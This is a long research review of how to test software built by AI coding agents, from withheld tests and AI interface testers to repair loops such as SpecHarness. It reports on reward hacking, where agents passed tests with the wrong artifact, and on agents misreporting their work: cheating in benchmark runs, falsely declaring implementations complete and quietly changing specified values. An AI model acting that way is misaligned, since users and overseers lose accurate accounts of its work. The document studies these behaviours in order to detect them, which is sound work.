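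A gap can also appear when visible tests have no influence on the agent. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of the situations where a user might need it, and failures are independent. Tests of single features would pass 90% of the time, and tests that combine three features would pass 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The gap would be 17 percentage points, even though the agent made no attempt to game the tests.

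The same doubt applies to one of the paper's own cases, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision. Its developers had never used the *SpecBench* tests, but the compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The developers had relied on another large set of tests, which contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but an untested requirement explains it just as well.

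Ma and colleagues deny that their agents were reward hacking, a term they say usually describes exploiting a faulty or leaky measure. A faithful copy would pass all their tests, the agents could not read the test code, and the instructions always named the library as the goal.

That defence is only partly convincing. The tests measured the table's behaviour well but could not reliably detect whether a library produced it, and some agents exploited that flaw. The third condition also made passing the tests part of the rule for when to stop. The researchers later describe putting the behaviour in the page as "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", which is close to what most people mean by reward hacking. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the agents did not recognise the problem, and the confident final messages are consistent with that.

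*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating separately from the gap between agents' scores on the test cases they had and on hidden ones. It covers 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on engineering tasks such as speeding up a database or reconstructing machine parts from drawings. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare the two scores, agents averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The researchers call this a deployment gap and warn that by itself it "is not evidence of overfitting", since the hidden cases may be harder. To find cheating, they read the records of all 2,912 runs and found attempts in 38, or 1.3%.

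Withheld tests are therefore better for measuring how much of a program fails than for finding out why. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a compatible result from programming problems on which agents could easily cheat. A language model judge detected clear cases of cheating well, and adding withheld tests improved detection only slightly.

### Choosing what to test and what to withhold

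The tests have to exercise what the user requested. Withholding some tests from the agent would not have exposed the unused libraries, because the demonstration page behaved correctly and would probably have passed a hidden 223rd test too.

Suppose a user asks for a swipeable row that other applications can reuse, with the to-do list as a demonstration. The tester can write a small page that imports only the row and try the 156- and 164-pixel drags there. If the tests must run on the agent's page, the tester can disable the row's swipe code and repeat the 164-pixel drag. If the task still disappears, the page is using other code to handle the swipe.

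This problem mostly goes away when the user asks for the application itself, as in the original eight-clause example, because the page is the product. It returns if the tester checks a substitute, such as a browser preview that an agent produced alongside an iPhone app. A swipe that works in the preview is weak evidence that it works in the app.

Withheld tests address a different risk, that the software works only in the situations the agent could test. The visible drags use a row 400 pixels wide, so a program with a fixed threshold of 160 pixels would pass them. On a row 300 pixels wide, the threshold should be 120 pixels. A withheld drag of 123 pixels on that row should delete the task, but this program would leave it there. Another withheld test could delete a task by swiping, press Undo, reload the page and check that the task is still on the list. Both tests follow from the eight clauses,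 so neither depends on a rule the agent wasn't given.

Agents can leave software incomplete when all the tests are withheld, as they did with the libraries. In a small experiment in *AgentSWE*, agents built two programs with different numbers of example cases to test against. The table gives average scores out of 100 on withheld cases, from three attempts each.

| Program | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
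|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

A few examples helped a great deal, but doubling their number did not help further. Success on the examples was a poor predictor of overall success. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, 11 newly built programs scored at least 90 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the withheld cases, which included requirements that the specification stated but the examples did not cover.

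Cole and colleagues found that telling agents to check their work more carefully did not improve their hidden scores. They gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, and told some agents to test every change against the provided cases and keep the old version unless the new one was better. Those agents became more cautious, resubmitting their work unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%. When the researchers asked the models to predict their hidden scores, the predictions averaged 21 points too high.

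A withheld test also becomes less useful once the agent learns about it. After the tester reports that the 123-pixel drag failed, the agent can write separate code for 300-pixel and 400-pixel rows, so the tester needs a new width to check whether the agent has implemented the 40% rule.

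## AI agents as testers of interfaces

Scripted gesture and clock checks are exact, but someone has to connect them to each new program. An AI tester could avoid this work by reading the specification, operating the program through its interface and deciding whether the result is right.

The tester first turns the specification into test items. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks each requirement into steps, each with a condition that must hold beforehand, an action, and an expected result. For the to-do list, the condition might be that "Buy milk" is on the list. The action would be to delete it, and the expected result would be that the task disappears and an undo bar appears.

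The model then chooses an action, and a tool such as Playwright or Appium performs it. The tester observes the result as a screenshot, text describing the page's structure, or both. It compares this with the expected result, gives a verdict and moves on to the next step.

Each stage can go wrong. The tester may leave a clause off its list, press the wrong button, look too late or misread the screen. Teoh and colleagues showed five models the same picture of a web page ten times each, asked whether the shopping cart contained only one item, and got seven distinct answers.

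### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a program lacks ten specified details. A tester reports eight faults, of which three are real and five are false alarms.

- Precision is the share of reports that are real: 3/8 = 0.375.
- Recall is the share of real faults that the tester finds: 3/10 = 0.30.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 0.375 × 0.30 / (0.375 + 0.30) = 0.33.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If 10 of 100 clauses are missing, a tester that reports all 100 as missing has perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Flagging everything earns a higher F1 when faults are more common, so an F1 score means little without the share of items that are faulty.

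### Testing from a short request

In March 2026, Kong, Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents on the whole process in *WebTestBench*. They created 100 web applications with Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites from written instructions. The agent received the instructions for an application, usually a paragraph, along with the running application. It had to write a checklist of up to 20 items and then check the application against each item.

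To establish which features were faulty, human annotators wrote a checklist for each application, tried every item and marked it pass or fail. They also checked each other's labels. Of the 1,750 items, 448 (25.6%) failed. The annotators kept changing any application that had fewer than three defects, so this figure doesn't estimate how often generated applications go wrong.

A model matched the tester's items to the human ones. If the tester had no item for a real defect, it counted as missed.

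None of the ten models reached an F1 of 30%. GPT-5.1 did best with 26.4%, with a precision of 25.8% and a recall of 33.3%. Its F1 is lower than those two figures imply, apparently because each score is an average over applications. One cause of the low scores was that the models' checklists were incomplete. They covered 60–66% of the items on the human checklists, and only 36–50% of the items about interaction, such as showing a message after a booking. The models also mistook slow-loading pages for faults, and they tended to pass an item when they saw no evidence either way.

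Kong and colleagues then gave four of the models the human checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 21.9% to 49.2%, and GPT-5.1's from 26.4% to 46.8%. A tester that has the eight clauses of the to-do list is closer to a model with the checklist than to one without it, since it does not have to guess what to test.

Even 49.2% is a modest score. A tester that marked every item on the human checklist as faulty, without opening the application, would have a precision of 25.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 41%. With a checklist that covered 63% of the faulty items and 63% of the working ones, this method would score about 36%, more than any model achieved by testing. All these models now have newer versions.

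### Testing from detailed steps

Teoh and colleagues report 96% precision and recall for WebTestPilot, which ran on GPT-4.1, an older model than those in *WebTestBench*. Their tests were much more explicit than those in *WebTestBench*. They wrote 100 requirements for four established programs, including an invoicing system and an online shop, and spelled out the steps and expected results. For each requirement, they planted one bug: a missing element, wrong data, an action with no effect or a link to the wrong page.

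The design also helped. WebTestPilot has a model write a short program to check the result, rather than asking the model whether the screen looks right. When a product is added to a shopping cart, for example, the program compares the cart's contents before and after to check that the old items are still there, the new one has appeared and the subtotal has risen by its price. PinATA, an earlier system that keeps its notes in ordinary prose, had a precision of 26% and a recall of 69% on the same bugs. WebTestPilot also detected 22 of 23 real bugs that the researchers recreated from public reports, compared with 15 for PinATA.

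These results depend on complete requirements. When the researchers condensed the text or removed a tenth of its sentences, the share of tests that WebTestPilot completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. They also excluded purely cosmetic bugs, including layout, so the 96% figures don't cover an undo bar of the wrong width.

### Testing without a specification

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave testers no specification or expected results. The tester received a running application, saw it only through screenshots, could take up to 300 actions and had to report anything that seemed wrong.

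The November 2026 benchmark has 95 planted defects in 20 web applications. The researchers derived 26 patterns from 3,595 bug fixes in open-source projects, and a model added similar defects to the applications. An automatic process then replayed the same actions on the clean and altered versions to confirm that each defect was visible only in the altered one. Two people checked each defect, and a third settled disagreements. Of 103 defects, 95 passed.

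The table shows where Claude Opus 5.5 lost defects in two harnesses.

| | Claude Code | Simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the relevant part of the screen | 94.7% of defects | 83.2% of defects |
| Triggered the defect | 87.8% of those reached | 81.2% of those reached |
| Recognised and reported it | 87.3% of those triggered | 61.5% of those triggered |
| Recall | 72.6% | 42.1% |
| Precision | 31.2% | 11.0% |
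| F1 | 43.7% | 17.4% |

The precision figures are too low because the applications already contained other bugs. When the researchers examined 20 reports from Claude Code with Opus 5.5 that matched no planted defect, 11 described real faults. If that share held for all such reports, precision would be about 69%, though 20 reports are too few for a reliable estimate.

The best newer model therefore finds most defects even without a specification, much better than any result in *WebTestBench*. The size of the improvement is unclear because the tasks and defects differ. Some recent models still miss most defects. In the simple harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a recall of 25.3% and GLM-5.3-Flash 18.9%. The benchmark included no OpenAI models.

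Some testers triggered a defect but treated the result as correct. One converted 421 to a Roman numeral, got CDXX (420) and reported that the converter worked normally. Another saw a window stay open after it had created an item and assumed the window was meant for creating several. A tester without the specification would also have no reason to expect a swipe in the version of the to-do list that has a bin icon.

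### Why interaction details are harder

An AI tester that has the eight clauses can still fail to check the five interaction details.

| Interaction detail | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| Swipe threshold of 40% | The tester cannot drag, or cannot control the distance |
| Row follows the finger | Screenshots before and after the swipe leave out the middle |
| Undo period of 5 seconds | The tester looks or presses Undo too late |
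| Gap closes in 200 milliseconds | The rows have stopped moving before the next screenshot |
| Layout changes at 600 pixels | The tester uses only one window size |

WebTestPilot can click, type, press keys, scroll and wait, but it cannot drag. Its median time per step is 29 seconds, so if it deleted a task and tried to press Undo in the next step, an undo bar that correctly disappears after five seconds would probably be gone. The testers in *WebTestBench* worked in a fixed-size window, with instructions to ignore responsive design and to rely on the page's structure instead of screenshots.

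*ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) found similar obstacles on a physical test unit for a car's infotainment system, the touchscreen that controls functions such as media and settings. ARIA divides the work among four agents. One chooses an action from a screenshot, another finds the matching element, and a third checks that choice. The tool then performs the action, waits three seconds and takes a new screenshot, which the fourth agent compares with the old one.

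ARIA gave a verdict on 28 of 30 scenarios in the September 2026 study. It detected all five known faults, although one of them sometimes ended in an error instead of a verdict. It also raised eight false alarms, so its precision was 5/13, or 38.5%. Four of the false alarms occurred because the models took wrong paths through the menus or misread the screen. The other four came from limits of the tools. ARIA could tap, hold, swipe and enter text, but it couldn't hold an item and then drag it. It also missed brief states between screenshots and sometimes lacked information about how to operate an element.

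A screenshot taken after a three-second wait would show the to-do list's undo bar but not the movement of the rows. It would also look the same whether the bar lasted four seconds or five.

Agents often drag badly even with a tool that supports dragging, as the earlier tests with sliders and signatures showed. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 short tasks with 97 kinds of web control. A person had completed every task twice, which confirmed that the controls worked. Average pass rates were below 60% for sliders, drag-and-drop lists and splitters (bars that resize two neighbouring panels), although people needed only one or two actions.

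An agent's success rate also depends on how it receives the page and selects elements, and the better method differs between models. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of all the tasks when it received a screenshot with a text description of the page and could select elements by number, but 48.9% with only a screenshot and screen coordinates. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with coordinates, completing 83.8% compared with 81.5% with the text description and numbered elements.

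### Recording the whole session

Video can capture what happens between screenshots. *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator called Cookie that records continuous video and sound while an agent explores a generated application. It gives its final scores for functionality and appearance only after the session ends. A copy of Super Mario seemed to have every feature in its code and first received 8 out of 10 for functionality. The score fell to 7 after the recording showed that the character could not jump far enough to clear the first gap.

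The researchers used Cookie to score applications that 13 models had built from 1,000 requests. For 132 of the requests, they compared its preferences between pairs of applications with those of human judges. Their preferences matched 61.6% of the time overall and 52.9% on functionality. When Cookie had only the source code and one screenshot, the match fell to 56.7% overall and 32.1% on functionality. That version appears not to have operated the applications, so the difference can't be attributed to video alone.

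Delaying the scoring made a larger difference, as overall agreement fell to 40.6% when Cookie scored after each step. Even the full version gives general scores rather than a verdict on each clause, and its scores differ from people's too often to establish whether a particular gesture works.

### A missing feature or a failed test?

When an AI tester reports that swiping a row does nothing, the program may lack the swipe action, or the tester's drag may not have registered. Kong and colleagues told their testers to mark any item they couldn't carry out as failed, which combines the two cases. A third verdict, "could not test", would separate these cases.

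ARIA has such a verdict, and its first attempts show why the verdict is useful. Azevedo and colleagues compared the four agents with a single agent that did all the work. The single agent wrongly reported faults in 18 of the 25 working scenarios, often because it mistook its own trouble with the menus for a fault in the system. The four agents wrongly reported faults in ten and ended another six in an error. After a stronger model repeated the doubtful scenarios, each version had eight false alarms.

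Repeated runs help when the tester's mistakes vary between runs. Suppose five of ten generated to-do lists have a working swipe, and the tester performs the drag correctly 60% of the time. After one attempt on each list, it reports all five missing swipes and, on average, wrongly reports two of the working ones, for a precision of 5/7, or 71%. If it reports a fault only after three failed attempts, and the attempts are independent, each working swipe has a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of being wrongly reported, and precision rises to about 94%.

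Disagreement between repeated runs suggests that an agent's verdict may be unreliable. ARIA found one known fault in all five runs, but on a Wi-Fi control that worked, it returned one pass, two fault reports and two errors. Repeating a test can also uncover more faults. GLM-5.3-Flash found 24.7% of the defects in *GUITAR-Bench* in an average run and 45.3% across four runs, though the combined reports also include the false alarms from each run.

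Repeating a test doesn't help if the tool has no drag action, because every run will fail in the same way. Testing a reference app, such as the correct to-do list used to test the scripted checks, exposes this problem. If the AI tester can't swipe there either, its report of a failed swipe is not evidence against the new program. A successful swipe in the reference app is less conclusive, because the new program may respond to a different kind of touch event.

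A person can settle most remaining cases by swiping a row on a phone. If that isn't practical, a recording of the test may show whether the drag took place. Checking only the reported faults would improve precision but not recall, so the person should also try some items the tester passed.

### Cost and reliability compared with scripts

Once written, a scripted check is much cheaper to run than an AI agent, because it uses no model. ARIA's scenarios cost an average of $4.64 each, including repeats with a stronger model, and first attempts took an average of 8.4 minutes. At those rates, one scenario for each of the eight clauses would cost about $37 and take more than an hour. Web-testing agents may be faster, but those in *WebTestBench* used between 0.87 and 7.43 million tokens per application.

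Scripts take more work to write and maintain. They can fail when a developer renames or moves an element, even if the program still works. Teoh and colleagues tested this by changing interfaces and checking whether each method could still find the same elements. WebTestPilot found 39 of 40, while three kinds of script found between 29 and 33.

Some systems combine the two approaches. WebTestPilot can save its actions and call the model again only when the page changes significantly. ARIA can replay a recorded sequence and use a model only to judge the final screen. Azevedo and colleagues have not yet tested how well this catches faults in new software versions.

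For the to-do list, an AI tester could locate the row and the undo bar in each new program, and a script could handle the drags and the timing. Someone should still check that the AI tester has found the right elements, because a script that drags the wrong part of the page will report that the swipe is missing even if the program includes it.

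## Feeding failed checks back to the agent

Once a tester knows which checks failed, the simplest next step is to give the results to the coding agent and ask for repairs. The agent edits the program, the tester repeats the checks, and the cycle continues until everything passes or someone stops it. Such loops have usually raised scores, but several experiments used the same checks to guide the repairs and to measure their success.

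In the rebuilding experiment by Adar and colleagues, people tested the builds. Claude Code and Gemini each rebuilt all ten research systems, and Cursor rebuilt seven, for a total of 27 builds. None of the original systems had public code. The agents ran on models from spring 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in Cursor, GPT-5.4. All three models now have newer replacements.

### From a paper to a graded program

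A script split each paper into text files and images, and Claude Code wrote a rubric from them. Its rubrics for 20 papers averaged 35 tests, with about five steps per test.

One test concerns Spellburst, a tool for making computer art. Each sketch is a box on a canvas, with lines to the sketches made from it. The tester deletes a sketch from the middle of a chain. The program gets full marks if it keeps the later sketches and connects them to the deleted sketch's parent, half marks if it deletes them too or leaves them disconnected, and no marks if the delete button is missing or does nothing.

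As a formula, the score introduced earlier is:

score = (2 × successes + partial successes) / (2 × all tests)

A program with 25 successes, 6 partial successes and 4 failures on 35 tests would score (50 + 6) / 70 = 0.80. Counting only full successes would give 25/35, or 0.71. Every test has the same weight, although one Spellburst test is an 11-step session that takes 15 to 20 minutes. Half marks can also hide how serious a fault is, since a program that destroys the user's later sketches gets the same half mark as one that only disconnects them.

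For the first build, the agent received the paper and a request to implement every feature in it, as a web application if possible. A researcher tried to start the program and pasted any error messages back to the agent until it launched, which usually took at most two or three fixes.

Some agents simplified algorithms or left features for "future work". Adar and colleagues connect this to standing instructions in the harnesses, such as "Avoid over-engineering" and "Keep solutions simple and focused". They therefore added a prompt telling the agent to compare its program with the paper and add whatever was missing.

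In its messages about Rescribe, a tool for adding spoken descriptions to videos, Claude Code first said the implementation was complete. After the extra prompt, it listed new features in almost every part of the program and replaced its simple method of fitting descriptions into pauses with the more thorough one from the paper. The agent had the paper from the start, so it could have found these omissions before saying it had finished.

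The same message contains a wrong value. In the paper, the program can extend a stretch of music only if the stretch lasts at least 30 seconds. The agent set the minimum to 10 seconds and noted the paper's figure beside its own, without explaining the difference.

Next, a person graded every test in the rubric and wrote notes on what happened. The agent received the graded rubric with an instruction to fix the reported issues. After a second round of grading and repair, the person graded the program a final time, so each build had three scores.

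### What two rounds of feedback achieved

The best version of each system scored 0.939 on average. The lowest of these ten scores was 0.80, and two systems reached 1. These are the best of up to nine graded versions per system, from three tools at three stages, so a researcher who uses one tool should expect less. The averages for the separate tools were lower:

| Tool | Systems rebuilt | Mean score | Range |
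|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 | 0.912 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 0.87 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.67 | 0.33–0.94 |

Cursor's small lead over Claude Code may depend on which three systems it did not rebuild.

The paper plots the scores before and after feedback but does not state the average gain. The score rose or stayed the same in 50 of the 54 rounds. It fell once in the first round (Gemini on the image tool GenAssist) and three times in the second (Cursor on GenAssist, Claude Code on the drawing tool Sketch-n-Sketch, and Gemini on the chart tool VizAbility). Each fall was smaller than 0.02, which on a 35-test rubric is about one test dropping by one grade.

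The study had no comparison group of agents that were only asked to keep improving, so some of the gain could have come from the extra work rather than the graded results.

The main demand was on people's time. Most automatic stages took under 30 minutes, and the first build of most systems cost less than $15. The first grading took one to two minutes per test, or 35 to 70 minutes for a typical rubric, and later gradings went faster.

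The wording of the notes also mattered. Some agents searched the rubric for the lines containing the tester's observations and skipped the definitions of success and failure. An agent that read only "code prepended" could not tell whether adding code at the start was right or wrong. The fault could then remain until the tester wrote a clearer note, such as "code prepended incorrectly". "The undo bar disappears after 3 seconds" could also look like a success to an agent that had not read the five-second clause.

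### What stayed wrong

Two rounds of feedback did not restore mage's drag-and-drop. The closest version was still Cursor's, which used a separate button. Adar and colleagues think real dragging would probably have required changes to the underlying chart library, which the paper does not describe in detail. Mage's creators could not easily recall how they had built it.

As with mage, the agents rebuilt B2, a system that connects charts to notebook code, as a web application instead of a notebook plugin. The copies had most of the original's features, but B2's author said they would not give users the intended experience. In the original, cells that update automatically relied on the notebook software, and the agents could not make this feature work robustly from scratch. With a different prompt, the researchers got part of B2 rebuilt as a notebook extension.

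Feedback from the rubric gave agents no reason to remove features that the original lacked. For example, Claude Code's version of mage supported a second charting library, which the paper mentions only as future work.

The rubric also could not test algorithms directly because a tester could only operate the interface. EvalGen is a system that helps people evaluate the output of language models. Its paper includes the system's prompts, but the agents ignored them and wrote their own.

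The researchers interviewed five people who had worked on Spellburst, B2 or mage and found them fairly positive. Spellburst's author said the design "maps pretty much exactly" to the original, but worried about a set of crowdsourced examples that an agent could not recreate. B2's author, who now develops tools for coding agents, was convinced that further prompts would add most of the missing features.

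The averages exclude one failed attempt. PromptPaint, an image-generation system, needed a graphics processor that the agents did not have. They tried outside services instead, which led to one error after another, and the researchers gave up.

### Grading repairs on the same rubric

The person who directed a build usually graded it too, and the researchers did not check whether different people would give the same grades. Claude Code, one of the tools being compared, also wrote the rubrics. It might include the same features in a rubric as in a program it builds, which would raise its score. Cursor did well on the same rubrics with an OpenAI model, so any advantage was probably modest.

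The choice of rubric writer could affect overall scores more. Gemini's rubrics for the same 20 papers averaged 10 tests instead of 35. Among the ten rebuilt systems, those with longer rubrics tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.74). More complex systems may need more tests, but a longer rubric also includes more details that an agent can get wrong.

A more serious limit is that the agents were graded on the same tests whose results they had already received twice. The average of 0.939 therefore shows how well they could satisfy a known list of tests. It is weaker evidence about features the list omits, since agents in *SpecBench* often did much worse on withheld tests than on visible ones. An agent can also satisfy visible tests with the wrong artifact, as the data-table experiment showed.

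Gemini's rubrics covered the same papers, and the agents had not received them. Adar and colleagues could therefore have graded the final programs on those rubrics to partly check whether the repairs extended beyond the tests that prompted them, but they report only a comparison of the rubrics' size and detail.

### Replaying recorded actions

Automatic loops replace the human tester with software. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RILA, a system tested on *IWR-Bench*, the benchmark of webpages rebuilt from videos. A model writes a first version of the page. RILA opens it in a browser, repeats the clicks, typing and scrolling from the original video, and takes a screenshot after each successful action.

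A second model, the critic, compares the results with the original and writes repair instructions. The first model then edits the code. RILA runs three rounds, scoring each new version and starting each round from the best version so far. The score is the average of the share of actions that succeeded and the visual similarity to the original.

RILA stops replaying at the first failed action, just as a real user might get stuck there. If the third of eight actions fails, only two count as successes, even if the last five would have worked. With a visual similarity of 0.75, the page would score (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.50. Repairing the third action could raise the score to 0.875.

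The table gives the benchmark's own scores, out of 100, before and after three rounds with Kimi-K2.6 as the critic.

| Model that wrote the code | Functionality | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.9 → 63.4 | 66.7 → 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 → 58.2 | 68.9 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.3 → 46.9 | 54.7 → 58.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training | 36.1 → 53.9 | 58.5 → 66.0 |

Every model improved, and functionality improved more than appearance. The extra training used synthetic webpages whose interactions all worked in a browser.

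To find out which parts of RILA helped, the researchers removed them one at a time, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. Read from the top, this table adds the parts back:

| Version | Functionality | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.3 | 54.7 |
| Three rounds of criticism, rewriting the whole page each time | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| Small edits instead of rewriting | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Critic also receives results from the browser | 44.5 | 58.1 |
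| Each round starts from the best version so far | 46.9 | 58.4 |

Functionality rose by 12.6 points, 9.8 of which came before the critic received anything from the browser. Adding the browser results raised functionality by only another half a point, though it clearly improved appearance. One likely reason is that the critic was a far larger model than the one writing the code, so its advice helped even without a test. Starting from the best version added 2.4 points, and this step does require running the page.

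The gains also have the same weakness as those from the human rubric. The coding model never receives the list of recorded actions, but the critic's advice reflects how those actions went, and the benchmark scores the page on the same recording. On a second benchmark, *Interaction2Code*, the share of interactions that worked rose only from 85.1% to 87.7%.

Keeping the best version protects only behaviour that affects the score. Suppose an edit to the to-do list repairs the Undo button but breaks a working swipe. RILA does not replay swipes, so the score would still rise, and the next round would start from the version with the broken swipe.

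### Letting an agent try the program

*IWR-Bench* supplies a recording of the correct behaviour, which most software projects do not have. *PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI tester that explores the program with mouse and keyboard. Its benchmark has 43 applications, including games, text editors and media players. The coding agent must write a missing function central to how the application works, such as the code that responds to user actions.

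In one version of the game Flappy Bird, the bird flew through the pipes, though hitting them should have ended the game. The program never crashed, so an error log would have been empty. In a version of the number puzzle 2048, the digits were white on a white background. The tester noticed that nothing visible was changing, and the repair agent fixed the colours. Testing and repair repeat for up to six rounds.

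The table shows what the interface tester contributed on the Python applications. "Runs" is the chance that at least one of three attempts executes. "Plays" is the chance that at least one also passes the unit tests and behaves correctly when the tester uses it.

| Model | Measure | No repair or interface tester | Repair without the interface tester | Repair with the interface tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
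| GPT-5-mini | Runs | 14.3% | 24.1% | 26.8% |
| | Plays | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Runs | 17.2% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| | Plays | 5.9% | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Runs | 20.9% | 34.2% | 38.1% |
| | Plays | 5.9% | 9.3% | 18.9% |

When the agent repaired programs using error messages and code, many more of them ran, but only slightly more behaved correctly. Adding the interface tester about doubled the number that played correctly but changed the number that ran very little. This fits the idea that an agent repairs the kind of fault its feedback describes.

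The same AI tester both ended the repair loop and decided whether a program counted as playable, so some of this gain may come from passing that tester's checks rather than from better programs. Three software engineers checked 200 of its verdicts and largely agreed with them (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Repeating the comparison with a different model as the judge barely changed the ranking of methods. The models tested are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can build.

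The tester takes each screenshot one second after an action. It missed faults that appeared only above 60 frames per second or only after two minutes of play. Peng and colleagues found such faults in four of the 43 projects.

### Scoring repairs with a separate test

In *Coding with Eyes* (April 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues gave models screenshots of 984 real desktop applications with written instructions, and asked for working copies. Their system, VF-Coder, keeps the feedback separate from the scoring. One agent plans the work, a second operates the program and looks for faults, and a third repairs the code. A script that these agents do not receive then scores the result by checking for the required elements, colours and layout, clicking on controls, typing text and choosing from menus.

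| Version, using Gemini 3 Flash | Applications that passed every step | Visual similarity (out of 1) | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.7% | 0.43 | $0.01 |
| Repair from code and command output | 24.8% | 0.52 | $0.14 |
| Second agent also operates the program | 27.6% | 0.54 | $0.20 |
| Repair agent also receives a screenshot of the fault | 28.3% | 0.56 | $0.21 |

The full loop completed about 65 more applications than a single attempt. Roughly half of the gain came from ordinary repair that didn't involve looking at the interface. Operating the program added about 28 applications, and including a screenshot of the fault added six more, so a written description seems to have been nearly enough for the repair agent.

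VF-Coder cost about 14 times as much as a single attempt, and seven in ten applications still failed at least one step. Cursor's command-line agent, using the same model, passed 25.5% for $0.17. It did slightly better than VF-Coder on clicks (73.6% against 71.3%) but worse on colours and layout. For functionality alone, this experiment gives little reason to prefer VF-Coder to a good general-purpose agent.

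### Who decides that the work is complete?

In an ordinary harness, the agent stops when it judges it has finished, regardless of earlier feedback. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe SpecHarness, which takes that decision away from the agent. They tested it on 87 tasks that mostly involve producing files, with seven models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

Before the agent starts, a model extracts the requirements from the task instructions and other material the agent can read. SpecHarness makes a requirement binding only if it has a reliable automatic check that always gives the same answer for the same files. Subjective or untestable requirements stay in the instructions as advice. When the agent asks to finish, SpecHarness lets the agent finish only if every binding requirement has passed. Otherwise, it reports which ones have not, and the agent can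 make repairs and ask again.

Each pass applies only to the version that SpecHarness checked. If the agent later edits a file that the result depended on, the pass expires and the check has to run again. In a test with 248 deliberate changes to files and other dependencies, SpecHarness never accepted an outdated result when it used this rule. Without the rule, old passes still counted after all 248 changes. For the to-do list, an agent that fixed the undo bar would have to pass the swipe check again if both used the same file, which would show whether the fix had broken the swipe.

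The benchmark's official tests took no part in this process, and neither the agent nor SpecHarness had access to them. The average results for the seven models were:

| Measure | Ordinary harness | SpecHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed the official tests | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| Extracted requirements that the result did not meet | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Runs accepted as complete that failed the official tests | 32.8% | 12.8% |

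The improvement in the first row is good evidence that checks can help with tests the agent has never seen. Using the checks took 53% more tokens and 24% more time, not counting the work of preparing them.

Most of the improvement probably came from the checks and repairs themselves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the pass rate rose from 71.3% to 85.1%. Without the mechanism that officially records which requirements have passed, the rate was still 81.6%, three tasks lower. But removing it raised the share of runs wrongly accepted as complete from 6.9% to 25.3%. The mechanism therefore did more to prevent false reports of success than to improve the work.

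Li and colleagues also tried enforcing checks that had not passed their reliability tests. SpecHarness then accepted fewer bad results, but it preserved 90.3% of the ordinary harness's successes, down from 96.8%. A faulty check can keep an agent from finishing or make it try to fix something that already works.

SpecHarness's usefulness for interfaces depends on which checks someone supplies. One of its tasks is to build an interactive chart for a web browser. The worked example from this task checks that the required files exist and that the page uses a local copy of the charting library. A page could pass both checks and still not respond to a click.

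### Which details each loop can help repair

An agent may repair a fault that hasn't been reported to it, as happened with the general request to add missing features. But a loop can reliably direct a repair only if its checks detect the fault. The table shows the five loops applied to the to-do list.

| Loop | Feedback to the agent | Faults it could report | Faults it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
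| Person with a rubric | Grades and notes for each test | A missing swipe; rows that jump | A gap that closes in 300 milliseconds instead of 200 |
| RILA | Advice based on recorded clicks, typing and scrolling | A missing undo bar; an Undo button that does nothing | A missing swipe; an undo period of 3 seconds |
| PlayCoder | An AI tester's report, based on screenshots | A missing undo bar; unreadable text | A missing swipe; rows that jump |
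| VF-Coder | Fault descriptions and screenshots | A missing or badly placed undo bar | Rows that jump; an undo period of 3 seconds |
| SpecHarness | Results of automatic checks | Any clause with a reliable check | Any clause without one |

Feedback from a person covers the widest range of problems, but its precision is limited. A tester with a phone can tell that a row does not follow the finger, but probably not that it deletes at 45% of its width instead of 40%. Someone also has to tell the tester to resize the window, or the undo bar's second layout may never appear.

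RILA and PlayCoder cannot swipe. PlayCoder's tester can click, type, press keys, scroll and wait, so it might detect an undo bar that never disappears. But like the other AI testers that rely on screenshots, it has trouble with short delays and movement.

SpecHarness could check all five interaction details if a developer gave it the scripted drags, simulated clock and layout measurements described earlier. If it couldn't simulate touch, the swipe clause would be only advisory, and the agent could finish without implementing the swipe. The researchers did not test such interface checks, and none of the four automatic loops has a published success rate for repairing gestures or delays.

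A scripted check can at least give the agent a precise report. After a failed drag, the report could show that the row was 400 pixels wide, the finger moved 164 pixels left, and the task stayed on the list, although the clause requires deletion past 40% of the row's width. This gives the agent the action, the result and the requirement together, which the agents that read only the tester's notes lacked.
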